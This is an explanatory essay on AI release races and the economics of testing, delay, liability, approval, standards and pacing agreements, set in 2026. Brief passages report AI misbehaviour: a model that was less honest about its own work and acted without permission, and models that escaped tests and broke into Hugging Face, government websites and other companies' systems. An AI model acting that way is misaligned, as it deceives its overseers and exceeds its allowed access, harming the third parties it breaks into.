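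GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without permission more often, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

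Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anybody would debate OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. He told the Science Media Centre, in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. His comparison suggests why we can learn less about racing from this case than we might first think. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm drops a product that has failed its test, however strong the competition. The pressure to be first matters when the test is still to come or the result is unclear, as it was for the GPT-4o update. But real results are seldom a simple pass or fail, and OpenAI could have set a lower bar.

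### Why companies might hold back

The companies say they held these models back because of the danger, and that is believable given what they knew at the time. They may also have had other motives.

Reputation probably mattered more in September 2026 than it had a year earlier. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week before cancelling GPT-6.1, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Another accident so soon would have been especially embarrassing. It might also have put off investors, although a company preparing to sell shares also has a reason to show rapid growth.

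Government pressure may have played a part even without a formal request. Beaumont (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump. The timing would have suited a company that wanted to look responsible, but it could also be a coincidence, since the launch was only days or weeks away.

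None of the companies gave liability as a reason, and it is difficult to separate from reputation because the same accident would expose a company to lawsuits and damage its reputation. Liability may have become more important after the Hugging Face break-in, which harmed an identifiable company that could sue.

A developer also loses less by holding a model back if it can replace it soon. OpenAI said it would focus on future models, which it expected to be more capable than GPT-6.1, and it could keep selling its existing models in the meantime. A start-up with only one product would have found the same decision much harder.

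A developer can also profit from a model it never sells. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought training should stop. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A company that keeps such a model to itself loses sales, but using it to build the next model may be worth more.

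Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Events that summer support this last point. Anthropic's models broke into three companies during tests, and *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that both developers acknowledged switching off safeguards they use for the public versions.

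METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that tests before release do not catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. Outside testers may finish too late even when a company cooperates with them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI's staff were using the model widely.

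## What early release and delay cost society

A race reduces the firms' own profit, but other people may lose much more. In the two-firm example with a perfect test and a strong first-mover advantage (k = 0.9), racing lowers the firms' joint profit by 0.10. To measure the effect on everyone else, suppose that a safe product also gives consumers a benefit of C = 1 per period, and that an accident does total harm of D = 3, of which the firms pay L = 1.

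Under Choi and colleagues' welfare formulas, society's total gain is then 1.1475 if both firms wait and 0.3975 if they race. Racing reduces society's gain by 0.75, which is seven and a half times the firms' loss.

With a perfect test, racing affects only what happens in the first period. There is a 45 per cent chance that a customer gets a safe product one period sooner, which is worth 2 to the firms and consumers together, and a 55 per cent chance of harm. This gives:

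social loss from racing = λD − (1−λ)(1+C) = 0.55D − 0.90

| Total harm from an accident (D) | Firms' loss | Net loss to everyone else | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.45 (a gain) | −0.35 (a gain) |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 54.00 | 54.10 |

The firms behave the same way in every row because they always pay 1 for an accident. When total harm is below about 1.64, society gains from the race because consumers get safe products sooner, even though the firms lose. Choi and colleagues prove that if the harm is large enough and the two periods count equally, any race that lowers joint profit also lowers social welfare.

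If either product could cause a catastrophe on its own, however few people used it, the chance of harm would be 67 per cent instead of 55. At D = 10, society would then lose about 5.8 from the race instead of 4.6.

### Why a firm may also be too cautious

A firm that ignores consumers' gains tends to release a product too late, but it may also ignore outsiders' losses, which pushes it to release too early and can cancel out the delay.

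A sole seller that skips the test gains a period of safe sales but expects to pay more for accidents. It prefers to release now if:

(1−λ) > λL × [1 − δ(1−β)]

For society, a period of safe sales is worth 1 + C and an accident costs D, so early release is better if:

(1−λ)(1+C) > λD × [1 − δ(1−β)]

Dividing the second line by 1 + C makes it identical to the first, provided that L = D/(1+C). The two errors therefore balance when:

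D/L = 1 + C

This holds for any risk and any quality of test. With C = 1 and D = 3, the right liability is 1.5. If the test is perfect, society wants an untested release only when the risk is below 40 per cent. A firm that pays 1 for an accident releases untested products too hastily, at risks up to 50 per cent. A firm that pays the full 3 does so only below 25 per cent, and so holds back some products that society wants at once.

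The balance corrects how firms treat outsiders, but they may still race each other. Raising liability to 1.5 happens to end the race in the worked example, where the risk is 55 per cent. But at a risk of 45 per cent, two firms with that liability would still race, leaving themselves worse off by 0.125 and society worse off by 0.25.

### What longer tests gained and lost for heart patients

Few studies measure both the benefits and the harms of delaying a product. Grennan and Town used hospital data from 2004 to 2013 to measure both for coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. European and American regulators both required evidence that a stent was safe, but American regulators also required evidence that it worked well, which usually meant a large randomised trial.

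On average, American doctors had 11 stents to choose from, while European doctors had 39. Stents sold in both markets reached America ten months later. But only 20 per cent of the stents sold just in Europe had a published trial, compared with 85 per cent of those approved in America, and the European trials were much smaller.

The trials seem to have taught doctors something. While a stent was in an American trial, European hospitals' use of it rose and became steadier. Stents outside such trials showed neither change. Grennan and Town used these patterns to estimate how testing affects doctors' choices, holding prices and the range of stents fixed:

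| Testing before sale | Examined patients who receive a stent | Average loss per stent from overestimating its quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European requirements | 24.0% | $560 |
| 6 months more | 26.4% | $429 |
| 12 months more | 27.9% | $348 |
| 24 months more | 29.7% | $252 |

Each additional month of testing yields less information than the one before, but still delays patients' access and costs the manufacturer about $1.6 million. Grennan and Town calculate that, with 12 more months of trials, 76 new stents would enter the market over ten years if manufacturers ignored the cost of the trials, but only 32 if they dropped every stent not expected to recoup that cost. Patients would lose proportionally less, because the stents dropped first tend to be the worse ones.

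Weighing all this, they estimate that the best trials would last 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required, bringing them close to American practice. Patients and manufacturers together would gain about 4 to 6 per cent. Europe also learned from American trials without paying for them. Allowing for that, the best extension falls to 6 to 13 months and the gain to 1 to 3 per cent.

Manufacturers would probably not have run such trials voluntarily, since the trials often cost them more than they gained in profit. They had an incentive to test too little even though nobody was racing to beat a deadline.

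The best length of a trial depends heavily on the product. If doctors had been half as uncertain about new stents, almost no additional testing would have been worthwhile. If no stents had already been on the market, the best extension would have been seven or eight months, because patients would have lost more by waiting. In practice, patients lost little by waiting because new stents were no better on average than earlier ones, and patients gained mainly from greater variety. A delay would do more harm in a market where each new product is much better than the last.

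As trials become more accurate, the best testing period first gets longer and then shorter. Doctors learn too little from an inaccurate trial to make waiting worthwhile, but they soon learn most of what they need to know from a very accurate one.

Grennan and Town found almost no learning from ordinary use, probably because nobody systematically recorded which stents led to which outcomes. If such records had been free and as informative as trials, Europe would have needed no additional trials, and the total gain would have been 15 to 18 per cent. This supports releasing products to learn from their use, but only if somebody collects the results. The study also provides little evidence about rare disasters, because it compares standards of evidence for how well a stent works, and both regions already checked for safety.

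### When skipping precautions pays

Precautions can slow development as well as release. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies that compete for a large prize, such as dominance in some use of AI. A company that skips precautions works s times as fast, but with probability p a disaster wipes out everything it has earned. Over time, companies copy whichever approach earns more.

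In a short race, where the prize matters much more than any sales along the way, two careless companies finish s times sooner than two careful ones and keep their winnings with probability 1−p. They therefore do better than careful companies if s(1−p) is greater than 1, or:

p < 1 − 1/s

But carelessness spreads well beyond this limit, because a careless company takes the whole prize from a careful rival. Careful behaviour wins out only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes development 50 per cent faster, the ranges are:

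| Chance of disaster without precautions | Best for the companies together | What companies end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skip precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Take precautions | Skip precautions |
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take precautions |

If the prize is very distant, companies depend on sales of intermediate products and may become too careful. In one example, a careless company has a 50 per cent chance in each round of being caught and losing that round's sales. With the paper's main figures for sales and the cost of precautions, careful behaviour spreads whatever the chance of disaster. Yet when that chance is below 33 per cent, the companies would earn more if they all skipped precautions. Being caught hurts a company more than it hurts the industry, because the company loses customers to its rival. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should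 sometimes encourage companies to take risks.

That conclusion depends on defining social welfare as the companies' average payoff. The results also hold when a disaster hurts the other companies in the race, but this measure excludes consumers and outsiders. If each disaster in a short race also cost outsiders ten times the winnings it destroyed, skipping precautions would be worthwhile only when the chance of disaster was below 3 per cent, instead of 33. The model is better evidence that companies can be too careful for their own good than that society should want them to take more risks.

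Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) varied who competes with whom in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. When a few companies had many competitors and most had only a few, careful behaviour spread over a wider range of risks. This reduces the need for regulation where precautions are worthwhile, but it could add to excessive caution where they are not.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

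The largest claims about the cost of delay concern AI that could make everyone much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use a technology that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a yearly chance of killing everyone. He treats this as a single decision about how many years of growth and risk to accept.

One more year brings growth at a rate g and a chance h of losing all future life. Jones measures the value of a year of life, v, in multiples of a year's consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. Society should continue as long as:

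h × v ≤ g

As people grow richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and need additional consumption less. At h = 1 per cent and g = 10 per cent, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If γ = 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being, while if γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

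| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The drop is sharp because well-being has an upper limit when γ is above 1. In Jones's figures for γ = 2, an average American's well-being today is 6 on a scale where death is 0 and infinite consumption is 7. Even infinite consumption would raise well-being by only a sixth, so people should not risk much for it.

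Jones also works out the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept in exchange for AI, compared with never using it and growing at 2 per cent a year:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

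Longer lives make a much bigger difference than greater wealth when γ is 2 or 3. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can directly offset a risk of death.

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that AI far more capable than humans might prevent most of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day by curing disease and ageing. If it raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would increase life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone exceeded 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, more than the original 40. If it added only 20 years, that limit would fall to 33 per cent.

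The 97 per cent figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and from counting a year of life in the distant future the same as next year. If each year counts for 3 per cent less than the year before, the limit falls to about 44 per cent. Bostrom also finds that if safety research reduces the risk over time, some delay is often best, typically a few years. The best delay is short when research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

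Jones also notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk is lower. A test that takes a few months is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent ban. Few people would object to postponing a 10 per cent rise in consumption by three months if this removed a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

### When the risk itself is in dispute

Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", and his answer depends heavily on them. At γ = 1, a risk of 1 per cent a year justifies 40 years of use, while a risk of 2 per cent means society should stop at once. Someone who thought the two risks equally likely would choose about seven and a half years.

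Averaging estimates of risk also gives pessimistic ones great influence. Suppose a regulator is 90 per cent sure that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 50 per cent. The average is 5.1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the estimate the regulator thinks is probably wrong. An expected-value calculation for a single release uses only that average, so it gives the same result for this regulator as for one with good evidence for 5.1 per cent, although the first has much more to gain from finding out which estimate is right.

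Working out the risk at which the decision changes can be more useful, because people who disagree about the probability of an accident may still agree on what to do. In the example with a perfect test and C = 1, society should test first if the risk is above 2/(2+D), where D is the harm an accident does. That threshold is 40 per cent if D is 3, about 6 per cent if D is 30, and 0.2 per cent if D is 1,000. People whose estimates range from 1 to 10 per cent would disagree about testing if D is 30, but they should all want to test first if D is 1,000.

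*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a similar approach to estimate how much to spend on AI safety. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. Jones varied the risk from AI between 0 and 2 per cent, and varied how much of that risk spending could remove. The best level of spending averaged more than 8 per cent of GDP a year, and was at least 1 per cent in most cases, even with no weight on future generations.

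The exceptions were mostly cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Nobody knows how effective such spending would be, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. The case for spending more is stronger, because it holds across a wide range of guesses.

### Who bears the loss

Social welfare can rise even though some people lose badly. If an accident in the two-firm race does total harm of 1.5, the race raises social welfare by 0.075. Consumers gain 0.45, while the firms lose 0.10 and the people who bear the external harm lose 0.275. Victims who are not customers have no reason to accept the race unless somebody compensates them.

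People also differ in how much risk they would choose. In Jones's first model with γ = 2 and a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction, an average American would want to stop using the technology at once. Somebody with half that person's consumption would want to continue for more than five years, because additional consumption is worth more to them. If use continues, everyone faces the risk of extinction, including those who wanted to stop.

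The harm from a delay also depends on a person's age and health. Someone who is gravely ill may die during a delay that would hardly affect a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom's calculation includes both people but deliberately leaves out those not yet born, who would lose any chance of life if humanity went extinct.

Giving weight to future people can favour either caution or risk-taking, depending on what AI brings. In Jones's model, if AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as future people count for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent, because many future people would live longer. Jones points out that the model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable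 risks.

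## Rules and agreements that reward waiting

A firm that waits on its own may lose customers without protecting the public from a rival's untested product. A government can change the firm's choice by making it pay more for accidents, by forbidding the release of untested products, or by reducing what it gains from being first. Firms can also agree among themselves to wait, but each has to trust the others to do so.

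### Making firms pay for accidents

Liability raises the cost of selling an untested product. In the running example, an accident does total harm of 3, and a safe product benefits consumers as much as it benefits the firm. A sole seller then makes the right choice for society if its liability is 1.5. At a risk of 55 per cent, that liability raises the expected loss from one period of untested sales from 0.10 to 0.375. With moderately similar products (ρ = 0.5) and a strong first-mover advantage (k = 0.9), being first is worth 0.131. This is less than half of 0.375, so the race ends and each firm waits whatever its rival does.

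A race remains possible if the products are either both safe or both unsafe (ρ = 1) and a firm that releases early alone would keep 95 per cent of the market. Being first is then worth 0.203, slightly more than half of the expected loss, and a firm will release if it is at least 92 per cent sure that its rival will too. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend setting liability at the level that suits a sole seller, then reducing the first-mover advantage or the similarity between products.

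Higher liability could do part of the second job. The table below assumes a perfect test, ρ = 0.5 and k = 0.9. Under these assumptions, society wants an untested release only if the risk is below 40 per cent.

| Liability (L) | Both firms release at risks | Either outcome is possible at | Both firms wait at risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 56% | 56–61% | Above 61% |
| 1.5 | Below 47% | 47–52% | Above 52% |
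| 2 | Below 40% | 40–45% | Above 45% |
| 3 | Below 31% | 31–36% | Above 36% |

Two competitors come closest to what society wants when their liability is about 2, and they are too cautious if they pay for all the harm. The best level of liability depends on how strongly the firms compete and how much consumers gain, and a court would struggle to measure either.

Courts are also slow and hard to predict. The 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* objects that judges and juries with no particular expertise would end up writing the first important safety standards. They would also have to decide who caused the harm. For example, a Chinese start-up sold an AI agent called Manus that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, so a court might have to divide the blame for an accident among three companies.

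Liability gives a firm too little reason to be careful when an accident could do more damage than the firm can pay for, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose an accident would do harm of 1,000 but the firm would go bankrupt after paying 20. Even if a perfect test is available, the firm skips it whenever the risk is below 4.8 per cent, although testing is better for society at any risk above 0.2 per cent. At a risk of 3 per cent, the firm expects to gain 0.37 from a period of untested sales, while the expected loss to society is 28. The firm also has no reason to pay for a precaution that would reduce the harm from 1,000 to 100, because it would lose 20 either way.

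Tan nevertheless argues that liability could deter rivals from rushing to deploy AGI. In the earlier example, where leading beats following by 40 and the AGI is unsafe half the time, a penalty of 80 for deploying an unsafe AGI would cancel the advantage. A penalty of twice the loss that a disaster causes each rival would go further, making leading attractive only when deployment leaves the two rivals better off in total. Tan admits that nobody may be able to collect the money after an existential disaster, but says that the penalty would still deter firms. This is hard to accept, because a firm that expects the disaster to ruin it would expect to have nothing left for a court to take. A government would have to collect the money before deployment.

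Compulsory insurance can reward waiting, since an insurer would charge more for a riskier release. Without it, developers have little commercial reason to guard against catastrophes, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Buyers notice common failures and avoid products that have them, but preventing a rare disaster gives a developer no reliable advantage over its rivals. But insurers also have little data on such disasters. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites a report that major insurers were trying to exclude AI from companies' liability cover.

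### Required tests and approval

Guerreiro and colleagues show that liability is weaker when a developer and a regulator honestly disagree about how dangerous a product is, even if the developer can pay damages. In their model, a single developer charges users everything the product is worth to them, so users keep none of the benefit and the right liability is the full external harm.

Suppose the product earns 2 per user and may do harm of 30 per user to other people. A regulator who thinks the chance of harm is 10 per cent expects a loss of 3 per user, and would not want a full release. A developer who thinks the chance is 2 per cent expects to pay only 0.6 per user, and goes ahead.

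The regulator could instead charge a tax before release, using its own estimate of the harm. But to set the tax exactly right, it would need to know what the developer believes. More optimistic developers would owe more, so every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

The rule that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend avoids this problem. If the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise, the regulator lets the developer release the product to a limited number of test users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw it.

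More test users make a useful result more likely but expose more people to harm. If the chance of learning about the risk rises with the square root of the number of users, the best number is:

test users = (R × N)² / 4K

Here N is the population and K is the number of test users needed to reveal the risk for certain. R is the expected benefit of the result per member of the population, divided by the expected net harm from one more test user. With a million people, K at 100,000 and R at 0.1, the regulator should allow 25,000 test users, which gives a 50 per cent chance of learning about the risk. A developer that ignores most of the harm has a higher R. If its R is 0.2, it will want 100,000 test users, so developers in this model experiment on too many people.

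Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so if the developer is right about the risk, the regulator's limit is too strict. They also acknowledge that powerful firms may influence the regulator and that compliance costs may discourage innovation.

Their model has only one developer, but a compulsory test could also help competitors that would like to wait but don't trust each other, provided the test is good. In the two-firm example with L = 1 and k = 0.9, requiring a perfect test would raise each firm's payoff from 0.237 to 0.287. With k = 0.7 and a test that catches only 85 per cent of unsafe products, the requirement would lower each firm's payoff from 0.237 to 0.209.

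An earlier version of the paper, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo (2023), found that neither approval nor required testing was enough, and recommended combining testing with liability. The 2026 version instead combines testing with approval, and finds that this works even when the developer cannot pay for the harm. It still favours liability where developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and the two mostly agree.

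Opponents of approval point to its drawbacks in medicine. The Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, calls drug approval expensive, slow and centralised, and notes that clinical trials cannot prove a drug safe for everybody. Il Foglio's *Everyone wants to control AI. But nobody really knows how* (2026) adds that rigid rules may favour dominant firms, which can best afford to adapt.

A regulator can also combine limited access with liability. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies AI that helps both attackers and defenders, such as Claude Mythos Preview. The longer attackers lack access, the stronger the case for high liability, because liability has more time to change behavior before an attack is possible. If the delay keeps a valuable model from many other users, a shorter delay with only partial liability may be better.

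### Standards and waiting periods

A minimum standard forbids release until a product reaches a set quality. In the example with Qi's functions, two racing firms make their first release after 0.38 years, at a quality of 0.32. A standard of 0.93, which takes 2.64 years to reach, would lead both to release on the date that is best for society. Neither firm could release earlier, and a firm that waited longer would lose customers to its rival.

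Qi concludes that weaker standards also help, but they can increase harm. With a standard of 0.5, both firms release after 0.69 years, because each does better by sharing the market then (0.233) than by following at 2.40 years (0.215). Compared with having no standard, the first product is better, but the second has a quality of 0.5 instead of 0.91. By Qi's measure, the two products together do slightly more harm, 0.50 instead of 0.47.

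A regulator also has to define quality in a way it can check. Qi reports repeated delays in writing the technical standards for the EU's AI Act and points out that firms can release first in countries without such rules.

Qi also considers a tax equal to the harm that a product of a given quality would do. This tax delays the first release from 0.38 to 0.78 years and raises its quality to 0.54. It makes firms take account of harm to outsiders, but the leader still gets the larger share of the market, so firms still race to release first.

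Qi claims that compulsory waiting periods make products worse. Under such a rule, a firm announces that its product is finished, stops developing it, and waits a fixed time before selling it. Qi argues that firms would announce earlier by the length of the wait, and so release a less developed product on the same date as before.

The payoffs do not support this. If the wait lasts w years and the leader announces at time a, the firms get:

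leader = e^(−0.1w) × 0.7 × value(a)

follower = e^(−0.1w) × 0.3 × value(2.40)

The wait reduces both payoffs by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger for a firm. The first announcement still comes at 0.38 years, with the same quality of 0.32. Qi uses a wait of half that time, 0.19 years, as an illustration and predicts an announcement at 0.19 years. But announcing then would give the leader 0.117 and the follower 0.210, so both firms would rather follow.

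A waiting period that is the same for every firm delays release without changing the product's quality, unless somebody uses the time to test the product. Letting firms improve the product during a short wait would not help, because they could announce an unfinished product early and then release it on the same date and at the same quality as they would have without the rule.

### Deadlines for reviewers

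A deadline can rush a review. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on applications within a set time. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that decisions clustered just before these deadlines.

An earlier study, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008), compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Drugs approved near the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a severe warning on the label. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

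The FDA prepared a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the 2012 analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. One possible objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline.

A separate study, which the Cato Institute (2021) summarised, offers some evidence against that explanation. It found that drugs approved when the FDA was issuing unusually many decisions, as it does in December, later had more adverse effects. Differences in disease, market size or review priority did not account for this, and the December drugs were no more novel than others. The evidence does not settle the dispute, but it gives regulators a reason to avoid rules that let an AI model go on sale when the review time runs out, even if testers have not finished.

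### Smaller prizes for being first

Firms have less reason to hurry if being first is worth less. In the two-firm example with a perfect test, L = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the firms can avoid a race if a lone early firm would keep less than 81 per cent of the market. If it would keep less than about 65 per cent, each firm waits whatever its rival does.

Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which give buyers an alternative to the leading company's product. But if many companies build on the same open model, their products may share its faults, and greater similarity encourages a race. Suppose open models reduce k from 0.9 to 0.75. If similarity stays the same, the gain from being first falls from 0.131 to 0.082, and the firms can avoid a race. If the products become completely alike, the gain is still 0.113, more than the expected loss of 0.10 from selling untested products,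 and a race is unavoidable. Choi and colleagues also propose giving academic researchers more computing power and data, which might encourage more varied designs.

Open models can also make the leading company move faster. Qi argues that a company expecting a free competitor will hurry to earn what it can before that competitor arrives. Developers also cannot recall copies of an open model that proves dangerous.

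A rule that let users take their data and an assistant's memory to another provider would make a lead less durable. It could also make a short delay do more harm to a developer, because customers would leave faster. In Zhang and colleagues' example, falling three and a half months behind cuts a developer's market share from 27 to 14 per cent. If easier switching made buyers 50 per cent more responsive to capability, the same delay would cut the share to about 10 per cent.

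Profit-sharing directly reduces the reward for deploying first. Tan sees it as a complement to liability, which raises the cost of deploying an unsafe system. In Tan's example, leading and following become equally attractive if the winner has to give the other firm 40 per cent of the AGI's value. If the winner has to give up half, each firm would rather the other went first, even with a perfectly safe AGI, because the leader pays the cost of deployment and gets no larger share.

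Profit-sharing can also encourage precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's run a 50 per cent risk of disaster when the winner keeps everything (μ = 1). If the winner gives the loser a third of the prize, both teams take every precaution.

Getting firms to sign a profit-sharing agreement is difficult. They have to sign before they know who will win, because a clear leader would be giving money away. Sharing profits also gives firms less reason to compete on price, so a competition authority may object.

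### Promises between rivals

A promise to wait needs a penalty for breaking it. In the example from Qi's functions, a firm could raise its payoff from 0.358 to about 0.501 by releasing just before a rival that kept its promise, so it will keep its own only if it expects to lose more than 0.143 by breaking it. If rivals would notice only half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 0.286. Outsiders can easily see when a company releases a model, but not whether it completed its tests or how fast it is developing the next one. Fudenberg and Koh's results on secrecy and distrust suggest that this lack of visibility could be enough to undermine an agreement.

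AI companies have mostly written their own safety policies and judged their own compliance. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that this arrangement is already breaking down at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, because any company that pauses falls behind the others.

Some companies' safety policies include provisions for competitive pressure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it will not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

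This clause could discourage a rival from dropping its safeguards, since OpenAI could soon follow and the rival would gain little. It also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for others. The rival's release would be public, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the rival's safeguards were comparable. The likely penalty for a bad decision is damage to OpenAI's reputation.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development or delay models when its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on, Qi reports. Choi and colleagues' welfare formulas support this for ordinary accidents. If the test is perfect, society does equally badly whether one firm or both release untested products, because a firm that waits loses its customers to its rival.

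Kaplan's argument is much weaker for a product that could cause a catastrophe however few people used it. In the running example, the chance that at least one of two untested products is unsafe is 67 per cent, and one firm's restraint would reduce the danger to 55 per cent. Anthropic's policy is about catastrophic risks, so this case seems more relevant. Anthropic changed its promise openly, so nobody had to detect a breach, and no regulator had the power to hold the company to the original promise.

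### Public rules in December 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, because the government used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models.

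The government would notice if a company released a major model without offering access. How it would respond is much less clear, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information.

In September, leading AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with the president. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might find a breach that outsiders could not otherwise see, but the government has no automatic penalty to impose because the accord is voluntary.

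Qi notes that in 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill with safety requirements for frontier developers, and that its replacement, which became law in 2025, requires only disclosure. Since August 2023, by contrast, China has required generative AI services to pass a security assessment before deployment.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties applied from August 2025, and from August 2026 the European Commission could fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. According to Il Foglio, the rules began on 2 August 2026 to affect the daily work of organisations that use AI. Choi and colleagues report that the Commission has proposed delaying parts of the Act until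 2027.

The Commission could discover a breach through a developer's documents or incident reports, and a fine of 3 per cent would be large. But the Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to wait for approval before release. A company can therefore release a poorly tested model on time and dispute any alleged breach afterwards. It benefits from doing so if an early lead is worth more than the expected fine.

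Slowing every leading developer at once would avoid penalising the careful ones. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites several recent works on this idea, including *How to Pace the US Frontier*, which made tentative proposals for American regulation in August. Anthropic's chief executive proposed pacing in September. In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

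OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity does not capture much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a limit based on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results and can make it more capable without improving its perplexity.

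A breach of such a limit would be hard to detect, because a company could exceed it with a model it used only internally. Rivals would need outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, and the companies would have to agree on a penalty in advance. An agreement among American companies would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Choi and colleagues therefore call for cooperation between the United States and China, and compare it to how the United States and the Soviet Union managed nuclear risks during the Cold War.
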